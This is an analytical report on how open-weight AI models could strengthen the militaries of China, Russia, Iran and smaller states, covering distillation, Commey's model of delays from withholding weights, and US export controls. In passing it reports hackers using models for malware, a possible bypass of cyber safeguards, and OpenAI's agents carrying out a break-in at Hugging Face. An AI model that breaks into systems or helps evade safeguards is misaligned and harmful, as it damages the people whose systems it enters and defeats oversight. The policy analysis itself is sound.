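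Computing power is the most likely constraint on using AI for staff work. Translation, document searches and software development require few changes to command, but providing these tools across a force of about two million people takes many servers on closed networks. The PLA was still requesting servers in 2026. Security approvals may also slow adoption, though there is little public information on how long they take.

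In combat, China's most likely constraint is a shortage of experienced officers who can judge a model's advice and have the authority to act on it. More chips would not fix that, and a better model would help only if commanders were willing to hear bad news. The shortage should matter less for cyber operations and long-range missile strikes, which a smaller group can plan from a few headquarters. Strikes on American ships depend more on finding the ships, so sensor data probably matters most for them. The PLA's many maritime requests suggest that its planners agree.

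The judgment about command is much less certain than the one about weights because it rests on purges, newspaper articles and researchers' complaints, which are only indirect evidence of how a PLA staff would perform. Better evidence would be repeat orders from field units for the same AI system, or accounts of exercises in which staffs using it beat staffs without it. Sun therefore recommends tracking repeat contracts and verified deliveries, but he warns that Beijing, which has already closed foreign access to several public databases, may restrict its procurement records too.

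## Russia, Iran and states with smaller means

Unlike China, most states have no company that trains large models, and Russia's AI companies are not close to the leaders. Russia and these other states have more to gain than China from downloading an open model, so they are a better test of whether published weights can strengthen a military.

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future*, Paul Scharre (2026), who runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that drones and AI are "leveling the playing field" between the United States and its adversaries. Anyone can buy cheap drones, and AI companies' advances spread within months. He expects every military and armed group to get tools like those the United States used to plan strikes on Iran.

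Scharre therefore thinks armies gain less from inventing a tool than from being the first to use it well. He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Scharre's essay is mainly a warning that the United States is losing its lead. Weaker states could still get little from the same tools, and the evidence on this varies a lot from country to country.

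### Language models in the Russian defence ministry

Russia's deputy defence minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, described the ministry's progress with language models in November 2026. The business daily Kommersant reports in *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026) that more than 2,000 people in over 35 central command bodies can now use a system on the ministry's restricted network. The system searches two commercial databases of Russian law, summarizes what it finds and drafts short notes. The ministry plans to add its own orders and manuals using retrieval. Khomyakov (2026) reports in *Russia’s Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* that a second platform, whose AI agents can draft regulations and make presentations, has more than 1,400 users.

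These are office tasks, the easiest kind to integrate. The figures come from an official with an interest in showing progress, and they measure access, not whether people work better. Still, this is more progress than Russian military specialists had recently expected. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reviewed their writings for *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The specialists rated the military's image and sound recognition at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but its text analysis at only 1 to 3.

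The Russian military has good reason to want text tools. One analysis that Bondar cites found that commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. A tool that halved this work would shorten planning by more than a quarter. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because a model can speed up drafting but not a superior's approval.

### Which models Russia uses

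Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, writes that Russia builds government and military applications on open-weight models, including Llama, the French Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Her evidence on language models is weaker than this suggests, because in the earlier CSIS study it comes mostly from the civilian job market. Large firms there prefer the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, while start-ups and research groups choose foreign open ones. She infers that the military will probably draw on the same tools, which is sensible but does not show that any Russian headquarters runs Qwen.

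Russian engineers know the foreign models well. According to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), Yandex's own models processed only 54 percent of the tokens on its business cloud platform in the first half of 2026. Qwen processed 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5 percent.

Russian officials may prefer not to name the model behind a military system, because Putin said in November 2025 that defence and the security services must rely only on domestic AI. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that the Kremlin considers foreign AI in its military unacceptable but unavoidable in the short term. A contractor that fine-tunes Qwen on Russian documents therefore has a strong reason to present the result as Russian. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*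 finds that developers are already building Russian AI products on open Chinese models.

The clearest case of a Russian military unit using an open-weight language model is that of APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. KCSI's *If You Can’t Beat Them, Steal* describes how researchers caught it using a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to generate commands for its malware. The hackers sent requests to a copy on Hugging Face's servers instead of running the model themselves, so Hugging Face could have cut them off.

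KCSI treats this as a sign that Russia lacks chips. A chip shortage seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a model of this size fits on a single H100, which a military intelligence service could surely obtain. Using someone else's server may have been more convenient. The case proves that Russia uses open models, but not how much the model added to what APT28 could already do.

### An open vision model in Russian drones

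The best physical evidence of an open model in a Russian weapon comes from the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian specialists have recovered and taken apart. It carries an Nvidia Jetson board and, according to Bondar, reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, an openly published vision model that finds objects in images. The largest standard version of YOLOv5 has fewer than 150 million weights, about 1/200 as many as the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4.

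V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems. Those it intercepted that October and November had no communication system, so nobody could have steered them or chosen their targets after launch. Bondar therefore concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. She also describes V2Us flying in groups of six or seven and apparently recognizing each other by markings on their wings, although she says she inferred this from images.

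Fully autonomous drones can also kill the wrong people. Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) discusses a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators said that no human had picked its final target. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such attacks, but the drone's missing modem is hard to explain if a human picked the target.

YOLOv5 dates from 2020 and has little to do with recent progress in language models. Russian engineers would also have needed to retrain it, because few publicly available pictures show camouflaged vehicles from above. Since mid-2025 the defence ministry has been collecting drone footage in a central database that links each recording to the pilot's personal number. The database lets instructors see whether a pilot is improving and provides training examples for AI.

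The AI guidance that Russia uses most widely is even simpler. The Molniya is a foam and plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages, at a reported cost of about $300. Once the operator chooses a target, the drone's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying it. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second version of the Molniya and about 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated and cost around $50,000 each.

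By contrast, the drone company Kronshtadt has promoted AI-coordinated swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that any had reached the front. By August 2025, industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. Her cases suggest that Russia does best when it starts with something cheap that soldiers have already tested and then pays to mass-produce it.

### What holds Russia back

Russia has too few chips to compete with Moonshot or OpenAI, but probably enough for its current military uses. At the rate Lambda measured, the ministry's 2,000 users would need about 64 GPUs if each sent one long document an hour. Bondar cites 2024 reporting that Indian firms had shipped Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 10,000 chips, though resellers may have charged more and much of the equipment may have gone to companies.

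Larger ambitions would strain this supply. Russia plans, under its AI strategy, to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. One exaflop is the peak speed of roughly 1,000 to 15,000 H100s, depending on the precision of each calculation. In May, the head of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind GigaChat, discussed buying Chinese chips to run it, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*.

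Russia is also short of engineers. About 3,000 AI specialists graduated in 2022, and the government wants 15,500 a year by 2030. Many technical workers have left the country since the invasion of Ukraine. According to Bondar, the defence ministry still gives much of its software work to Soviet-era institutes that are better at building missiles than software, and some of them collect users' requirements on paper questionnaires.

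Volunteers have filled some of the gaps with Glaz/Groza, software that takes a target's position from drone video and calculates how artillery should aim at it. The software does not need a language model, and it cuts the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes.

Much of this improvised software depends on foreign services. A guest author for the British think tank RUSI found 323 domain names and 387 internet addresses inside Russian military apps. More than 70 percent of them led to servers in the United States, and the apps relied on such services for weather and map data that Russia cannot produce itself. The apps would still need these services even if they used an open-weight model on a Russian server.

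The ministry's main attempt to connect its forces is Svod, a set of linked digital services for sharing targets and information about the battlefield. Shcherbinin told Kommersant that all six Russian force groupings were using it to some extent by September 2026, but that the ministry still had to add users and train instructors. Soldiers can report a fault by phone or chatbot, and developers then send out a fix. The ministry is also trying out AI tools in combat to analyze the battlefield, according to Kommersant.

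Accounts of Svod's purpose differ. Shcherbinin says it provides information and does not command troops. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, a Ukrainian report that draws on *Forbes*, says Russia wants it to compensate for rigid command and a shortage of experienced junior officers. The Chinese military has similar hopes for its own software. In both countries, inexperienced officers may miss the software's mistakes.

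Russia's army has nevertheless changed more than its reputation for rigidity suggests, and its drone units learn quickly. In 2024 it created Rubicon, a drone unit that took in experienced volunteers and sends its pilots along the front to train others. In 2025 it added a separate drone branch. But much of the infantry these units support barely learns the basics, and the army still sends some new contract soldiers into combat after three weeks of training.

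Open-weight models probably help Russia more than China, since Russia's own language models are weaker. But Russia's fighting has improved most through small vision models, targeting software and better pilot training. Its use of language models seems to be limited mainly by a lack of connected military data and trained users. A stronger open Chinese model would help Russia produce legal summaries sooner than it would help Russia conduct offensives.

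### Iran's missiles and America's AI

Iran is the main example in Scharre's essay. In the 39-day war that began on February 28, 2026, it launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. These attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and seven American service members died. The United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors. A Patriot costs around $4 million, about 114 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed drone. In June the Iranian government still held power and controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

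None of this shows that Iran gained anything from AI. Scharre attributes the loss of an E-3 early-warning aircraft and the damage to five refuelling planes to missiles, which are not a new technology. He also writes that most drones today are remotely piloted or use simple automation, such as following a preset route. *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026), CNAS's summary of an interview with him, describes the beginning of a "third missile age".

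In the war with Iran, it was mostly the United States and Israel that used AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that commentators who call this the "first AI war" mean the American and Israeli campaigns, while those who see a lesson for weaker states point to Iran's cheap drones and missiles. The war is therefore good evidence that cheap weapons help weaker states, but it provides little evidence on whether language models do.

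Iran adapted more through its choice of targets. It could not defend its own airspace, so it attacked radars, parked aircraft and economic targets to make the war expensive for its opponents. A model could help with this kind of campaign by sorting public photographs of air bases or translating ship-tracking reports. Anthropic caught an Iran-linked user doing similar work with Claude, but it can see only its own users, so its findings don't show whether Iranian units run open-weight models on their own computers.

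Iran is more likely to get AI for its drones from Russia than from a downloaded language model. It gave Russia the Shahed's design, and Russian engineers have since improved their version, the Geran, and added computer vision to some of the drones. Bondar cites reports that Iran used Russian-made Gerans against the United Arab Emirates in 2026. The two governments also signed an agreement on AI in 2025, though it is unclear how much Iran has learned from Russia's changes to the drone. Receiving finished drones would spare Iran most of the integration work, because the camera, computer and software already work together.

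Sanctions make it hard for Iran to buy thousands of GPUs, but a missile-planning or hacking team needs only a few to run an open-weight model. Iran would find it much harder to build something like Maven, which needs a constant supply of satellite images and a secure network that survives bombing.

North Korea probably has similar strengths in a more extreme form. It has capable hackers and missile engineers, very little access to legal chip markets, and a ruler with strong reasons to keep his officers apart. Its soldiers have also fought for Russia against Ukraine, and some gained experience of drone warfare there. It is unclear which AI models, if any, its hackers and weapons designers use.

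### Smaller states with strong technology

Some states that cannot train a leading model have the money, engineers and military organization to use one. If open releases benefit some states more than others, these states should gain the most. The table lists the relevant strengths of five of them and what is most likely to slow them down.

| State | Main strengths | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
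| Israel | Recent combat data and many engineers who have served in military intelligence | Enough careful review of the targets that models propose |
| South Korea | Its own AI companies and a large chip industry | Slow approvals for closed networks, and little combat data |
| United Arab Emirates | Money for data centers, and a state institute that publishes its own open models | Few citizens to staff technical units |
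| Turkey | Successful drone makers whose products have seen combat | Loss of experienced officers after the failed coup of 2016 |
| India | A very large software workforce | Equipment from many foreign suppliers, which is hard to connect |

These predictions are based on the five countries' general strengths, and it is not yet known how far their armed forces use open-weight models. South Korea's GeDAI chatbot shows that the defence ministry can get a language model approved, but not that officers work better with it. Israel's Lavender is not a general language model, so it is weak evidence about how armed forces would use downloaded ones.

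A state can gain from AI without gaining much from open weights. Israel and South Korea are close American allies and could probably buy access to hosted models that are a few months ahead of the open ones. For them, an open release mainly offers privacy and a guarantee that nobody can withdraw the model. That guarantee has some value, since even the Pentagon had to plan for losing access to Claude.

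Guaranteed access to a model matters more to a government that a supplier has already cut off. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter program for buying a Russian air-defence system. A Turkish planner could reasonably choose a slightly weaker open model over an American one that comes with similar political conditions. India, which buys weapons from both Russia and the West, has a similar reason to avoid relying on one supplier.

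Ukraine relies on private technology companies for cloud computing and for analyzing intelligence from drones and satellites (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie argues that such reliance is changing how much control states have over their own military power. An open-weight model would let Ukraine run one part of this system on its own computers, but it would still need the other services.

Among the five, I expect states with capable engineers but uncertain access to American technology to gain the most from open weights. Turkey and India fit this description better than Israel does. The gain would probably appear first in staff work and intelligence, where a few good teams can achieve a lot, and much later in large joint operations.

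### Free weights and a paid stack

Poorer states can download the same files, but they often lack the servers and engineers to run them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China's AI companies are repeating what Huawei did in telecommunications. They give the weights away, sell what customers need to use them, such as chips, cloud servers, software and technical support, and benefit from the customers' dependence.

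A defence ministry that cannot afford the eight B300 GPUs it needs to run Kimi K3 could rent them from a Chinese cloud company, but the free model would then have the same disadvantages as a hosted one. If the ministry bought its own Chinese servers, nobody could take back the weights, but it would still depend on the supplier for spare parts and probably for engineers to keep the system running.

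The model is the easiest part of an AI system to replace. A ministry could switch from Kimi to Qwen or Gemma in days if its software were designed for that. Software written for one maker's chips is much harder to move to another's. In the UNITED24 Media article, Sberbank executive Alexander Vedyakhin made this point about CUDA, the Nvidia programming tools that most AI software relies on. Connections to a ministry's own databases are also hard to replace, particularly if only the supplier's engineers understand them.

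This kind of dependence also affects states that are not poor, such as Russia. Russia's largest bank trained its own model but still went to China to discuss chips. The Russia Program concludes that Russia's drive for technological independence has mostly split up its dependence and moved it elsewhere. Russia is nevertheless offering its own AI to governments that want a national model but cannot afford to develop one, so they will have more than one supplier to choose from.

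Depending on a foreign supplier can be worthwhile for a state that has no engineers to run the weights itself. A supplier that installs the servers, connects the databases and trains the staff provides most of the integration the state lacks. This may be the fastest way to adopt a model for translating documents or monitoring phone networks. In a war, however, the supplier's government could hold back repairs and updates if it preferred the other side or wanted the fighting to stop.

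A small state can avoid much of this by limiting what it uses AI for. A model like Gemma 4 can run on a gaming card, which is enough for a few translators, and any competent technician can maintain it. Mali's surveillance system also runs on local machines, but it seems to have depended heavily on one consultant. That could leave the state dependent on one person instead of a foreign company, which would be a problem if he left and nobody else understood the code.

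Neither kind of supplier can change how an army promotes its officers or shares information, any more than American training did in Indonesia.

### How far AI has levelled the field

Ukraine is the strongest case for Scharre's argument. The US economy is about 140 times the size of Ukraine's, but Ukraine makes about four million drones a year and the US Army is acquiring only 50,000. Cheap AI guidance has also helped Ukraine get past Russian jamming.

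Ukraine drew on its engineers, factories and combat experience to develop drone guidance. Russia soon had similar guidance on its Molniya drone, which fits Horowitz's prediction that cheap innovations requiring little reorganization spread quickly. In Sudan, according to a Carnegie Endowment discussion, cheap drones have given both sides new ways to do damage. That can make a war more destructive without favoring the weaker side.

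*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a Carnegie Endowment newsletter article, warns that drones powered by language models could give the advantage back to richer forces. This is plausible because small onboard computers are limited. Almost any army can afford a module that follows a moving vehicle, but a drone that can reason about an unfamiliar scene would need a more powerful computer, and only richer armies could buy those in large numbers.

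Scharre's own essay also gives a reason to doubt that AI will help poor states much. He writes that a country's total computing power will determine its strength in AI, which is why he wants the United States to restrict chip sales to China. If he is right, a state with eight GPUs will not match one with 80,000 even if both have downloaded Kimi. His argument for levelling therefore applies better to China, which has many chips and strong models, than to Iran or Mali.

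There is a similar gap in the number of users. According to Scharre, the Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and more than a million have used them. Russia's defence ministry has reported just over 2,000 people with access to its main system, about 1,500 times fewer. Access does not guarantee success in battle, and Steckler expects even the US military to find it difficult to spread AI beyond intelligence analysis and decision support.

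The American difficulty gives smaller forces some opportunity, because they do not need to match the whole Pentagon. Ukraine concentrated on one problem, hitting vehicles despite jamming, and solved it better than richer armies had. A small state trying to do the same with an open-weight language model would need to find a job slowed by reading, writing or programming, such as translating intercepted communications or checking years of maintenance records for parts that are about to fail. The model would not make up for a shortage of missile interceptors.

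## What withholding model weights would change

Publishing a model helps a state's military only if the state could not have got something similar another way. Iran would have lost little if Amazon had kept Ergo private, for example, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available. If Moonshot had kept Kimi private too, Iran would have had to settle for an older model or look for a comparable one elsewhere. The effect of withholding a model therefore depends on how long the state would take to find a comparable one and what it could do with such a model.

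### Other routes to a similar model

A state can train a model itself, download another country's, steal the weights, buy hosted access through a middleman, or distill a model from a hosted model's answers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats these as competing routes and argues that withholding a model delays only those who lack all of them.

Few states can quickly train a strong model. The essay *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a computing cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, but that figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. One estimate put DeepSeek's total spending on infrastructure at about $1.3 billion.

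Downloading another country's model is much easier. According to recent estimates, open models match the best hosted ones after roughly three to seven months, so a state has to wait about that long for a free equivalent. But the foreign company or its government can stop publishing at any time.

A state can run the best hosted models offline, without further contact with the developer, only by stealing their weights. CNAS noted in 2024 that companies with closed models were spending heavily to prevent such theft. The states with the best hackers are probably the most able to steal weights. They include China, which needs the weights less than most states do.

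Developers of hosted models refuse customers from some countries, but a reseller or front company can open an account. Anthropic's cases from Yemen and Iran show that military users do gain access. When GPT-4 was new, OpenAI and Microsoft shut out several state-linked groups that had been using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for cyber operations, which OpenAI cited as an advantage of hosted models. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), points out that adversaries might use hosted models even when open ones are available. A hosted model is usually better, but a weapons program that depends on one can suddenly lose access and may reveal its plans to the developer before then.

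### Distillation

An engineer distills a strong model by sending it thousands of questions, recording its answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and training a smaller model to produce similar output. The smaller model gains some of the stronger model's skills and runs on the engineer's own machines.

Distillation is cheap at this scale. A team that collected 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would pay $10,000 for them, even at the deliberately high price of $50 per million tokens. The team can also start from an open-weight model, as DeepSeek did when it made the small versions of R1 from Qwen and Llama models.

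The best public evidence of military distillation is a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, described in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* (August 2026). The Jamestown Foundation had collected much of the material, and Reuters checked it and found about two dozen more cases with military links. Researchers connected to the PLA had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train small systems that they could run locally. Jamestown's Sunny Cheung, who analyzed more than 60 of the papers, thinks the researchers mainly wanted the models' reasoning. He told Reuters that getting a model to give a correct answer is fairly easy, but teaching it how to reach the answer is much harder.

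These papers and patents suggest that American hosted models offered the researchers something they could not get from open models, at least when they did the work. Withholding American weights did not stop them, because they needed only the text the models produced. TechRadar points out that American chip controls do not cover that text either. The papers and patents do not show that any PLA unit uses the resulting systems.

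The Trump administration has also claimed that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. TechRadar presents no evidence for the claim, and Moonshot would still have needed to train a very large model. If the claim is true, distillation matters even to states that don't do it themselves, because one skilled company with access to a hosted model can copy some of its abilities and publish the result for every other state to download.

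### How Commey models the delay

Commey's model starts with a developer who has a powerful model and decides whether to publish it. If the developer withholds it, other actors look for a substitute good enough for the same job. Commey assumes that each has a constant yearly rate of finding one, written λ (lambda). The probability that an actor is still searching after t years is

e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. With λ = 0.7, an actor waits about 17 months on average and has a 50 percent chance of still lacking a substitute after one year. If several independent routes are open at once, their rates add up. An actor with a rate of 0.4 through theft and 0.3 through distillation has a total λ of 0.7.

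If the developer publishes the model instead, everyone has it from the first day. The release therefore adds something only in the cases where the actor would still have been searching. If q is the model's usefulness to that actor, then

capability added at time t = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's starting values for λ, the rate at which each group finds substitutes for a withheld model, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, such as the many small teams that maintain open-source software. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds 0.39 to the attackers and 0.50 to the defenders after one year, so withholding it would delay the defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, and it can also reverse if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence.

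Commey then compares four release policies. He scores each one as the benefits of wider access minus the harm from attackers, including casual ones who could not have found a substitute, and minus a one-time penalty for weights that nobody can recall. A higher score is better, but all the scores are negative because the expected harm outweighs the benefits in every case.

| Policy | Score at the starting values | Share of 2,048 settings in which it is best |
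|---|---|---|
| Hosted or otherwise controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages come from varying thirteen inputs, such as how fast attackers find substitutes and how much casual misuse occurs. Controlled access is best in 2.5 percent of settings when casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2 percent when it is in the highest quarter. Safeguards help in the model because they deter casual attackers, although Commey assumes sophisticated attackers can remove them.

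Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the arguments, not to estimate real-world values, and warns that the percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in only 7.7 percent of settings with narrower input ranges, and in 32.3 percent with wider ones. The table therefore doesn't prove that safeguarded open weights are the best policy, because its results depend mostly on the ranges he chose. The formula for added capability is more useful because it shows what each side of the debate assumes about q and λ.

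### Three kinds of state

Commey applies the formula to defenders and attackers in cybersecurity, but it can also describe armed forces. The three states below and their values are invented for illustration and do not come from Commey. The first has companies that train strong models. The second has good engineers and a flexible army but no strong model of its own. The third has few engineers and poor records. A usefulness of 1 means a state can get the model's full military value.

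| State | q | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Added after 3 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong developer | 1 | 2 | 6 months | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Capable user without its own model | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17 months | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Weak state | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 years | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Which state gains the most from a release depends on how much time has passed. Over about the first three months, the strong developer gains the most, because it can use the model fully and has not yet had time to match it. After one year, the capable user gains the most. By then the strong developer would probably have found or built something similar, and the weak state still lacks an equivalent but can do little with the model. After about two and a half years, the weak state gains the most, though the amount is small.

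The weak state's result depends heavily on q. If better AI agents raised q from 0.2 to 0.4, the state's gain after a year would be 0.33, almost the same as the capable user's. A single value of q also hides differences between tasks, since q could be close to 1 for Mali's phone surveillance but close to zero for coordinating an air defence network.

Commey also allows for a delay between downloading the weights and using them, during which a release adds nothing. If the weak state needs two years to set up servers and train operators, its gain after one year is zero instead of 0.16. A six-month delay leaves the capable user's one-year gain at 0.35 but removes the gain from the first six months, when it would have been largest. Over the first two years, the capable user loses about 40 percent of its total gain. The strong developer loses the same share from a delay of only three months. A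 state that could soon have had a substitute must use a release quickly to gain much from it.

The delay should shrink with each release, because a force has to do most of the integration only once.

The table's values for λ also assume that no one else regularly publishes comparable models. Suppose foreign companies do, and a state waits four months on average for one. This adds a route with a rate of 3 per year, so the capable user's λ rises from 0.7 to 3.7. An American release would then add 0.02 after one year instead of 0.35. Anyone now deciding whether to withhold an American model that is ahead of the open ones is in roughly this situation.

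Foreign releases fit Commey's model imperfectly. They arrive on a fairly regular schedule instead of at random, and every state gets them on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that each actor searches independently. He acknowledges that this leaves out shocks that affect everyone at once. If China stopped publishing, dozens of states would lose their substitutes at the same time.

### What a state's own forces and allies gain

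Withholding a model also keeps it from friendly forces, unless the developer gives them private access. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 brief from the think tank CSIS, argued that open models could help the Pentagon find more suppliers, maintain its AI systems, run models securely on its own computers, and cover specialized tasks that commercial developers neglect.

The most original argument is about maintenance. A military system that uses a language model needs regular retraining as conditions change. If only the developer has the weights, only the developer can do this, so it can charge more for it. With open weights, another contractor could take over. CSIS compares this to a helicopter program worth nearly $70 billion, in which the US Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion below the winning one because it did not include complete technical data for maintenance. CSIS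 called its evidence preliminary and did not estimate how much money open models would save.

Pentagon interest in open-weight models grew after OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025. The larger GPT-OSS model runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. That November, CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarized a *WIRED* report that the prospect of secure, customizable AI that works offline attracted the military and its contractors. The report describes demand but does not show that units perform better with these models.

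The dispute over Claude gave the Pentagon a more urgent reason to use open-weight models. According to Commey, a June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable or substantially change the systems their missions depend on. It also lets them adapt commercial or open-source systems when standard commercial access does not suit the mission. An open-weight model on a government network automatically meets the first requirement.

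Cyber defenders may also need a model that will handle real attack code. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first sent the evidence to hosted commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The company then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions with its own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Military network defenders could have the same problem. Public release is not the only remedy, because a developer could relax the safeguards for approved users, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models.

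The United States has the best hosted models, so open ones mainly offer it insurance, lower costs and use on isolated networks. To get these benefits, it needs American or allied models that it trusts, since its military is unlikely to put a Chinese model such as Kimi on a secret network. Hedlin (2026) therefore wants Washington to make safer American open models a national priority, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

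Allies gain more from open weights because they cannot count on the United States for access. In 2024 NTIA expected open American models to strengthen ties with South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland, among others.

Developers could also give friendly forces a head start by sharing a model with them first and publishing it later. Commey calculates the chance that a chosen defender puts a model to use before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

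chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defender's yearly rate of putting the model into use, λ is the adversary's yearly rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's starting values and a one-year head start, the chance is about 70 percent. His μ assumes defenders need about five months on average. If they needed fifteen months, the middle of the range that Kane and Chaudhry report for certifying software on a government network, the chance would fall to 38 percent because defenders would spend much of their head start on approvals.

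### American controls on models and chips

In 2024 NTIA concluded that open weights could let rival states improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially", but that the extra risk compared with what those states could already do was unknown. It also worried that releases would undermine chip controls, since a rival can download a model without having the chips to train one. At the time, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, so withholding them would have denied rivals much more than it would now.

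Chip controls slow a rival's training of new models and limit how many people can use the ones it has, lowering both λ and q in Commey's terms. Commey notes that the controls cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained.

American chip policy has moved in both directions during 2026. A January rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to eligible buyers in China. Guidance in May kept a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by buying through a foreign branch. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November on Chinese companies' remote access to computing. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026)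 expects chip controls to delay China without securing a lasting American lead. A delay can still help if American forces use the time.

On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, reported that officials cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards, and that this was the first time Washington had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone.

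The models were down for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as a model any company could run on its own hardware. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a company cannot prepare a major release overnight. R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, argues that the order helped Chinese developers and showed other countries that Washington could switch off American AI. R Street gives no figures for the first effect, but the second is hard to deny, because an allied ministry that relied on those models would have lost them along with everyone else.

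In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that every user needs and only a few suppliers can provide. Advanced chips fit this description well. So does rented computing, because cloud companies can check who their customers are. Weights stop being a chokepoint once several companies in different countries publish similar ones.

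American industry mostly opposes limits on open weights. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, more than 200 companies and organizations urge policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. They admit that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrower laws against unlawful copying. The signers include Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir (which runs the Maven system), but not Anthropic. Several signers earn money when customers run their own models, because they sell the chips, cloud servers or software used to do so.

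The argument that open release helps defenders is sound for software, where anyone with a good model can help find and repair flaws. It applies poorly to most other military uses. For example, a model that plans missile strikes does not help the other side stop the missiles.

### Whether China will keep publishing

American restrictions would be more effective if China restricted its own models too. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and evidently judged the risks acceptable. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investors and talent, and put Chinese technology into offices around the world. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own computers. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind,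 since China already watches its internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

Others have expected a change for similar reasons. In July, the policy researcher Mark Witzke said in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that China might judge models as strong as Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to publish. The same month, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

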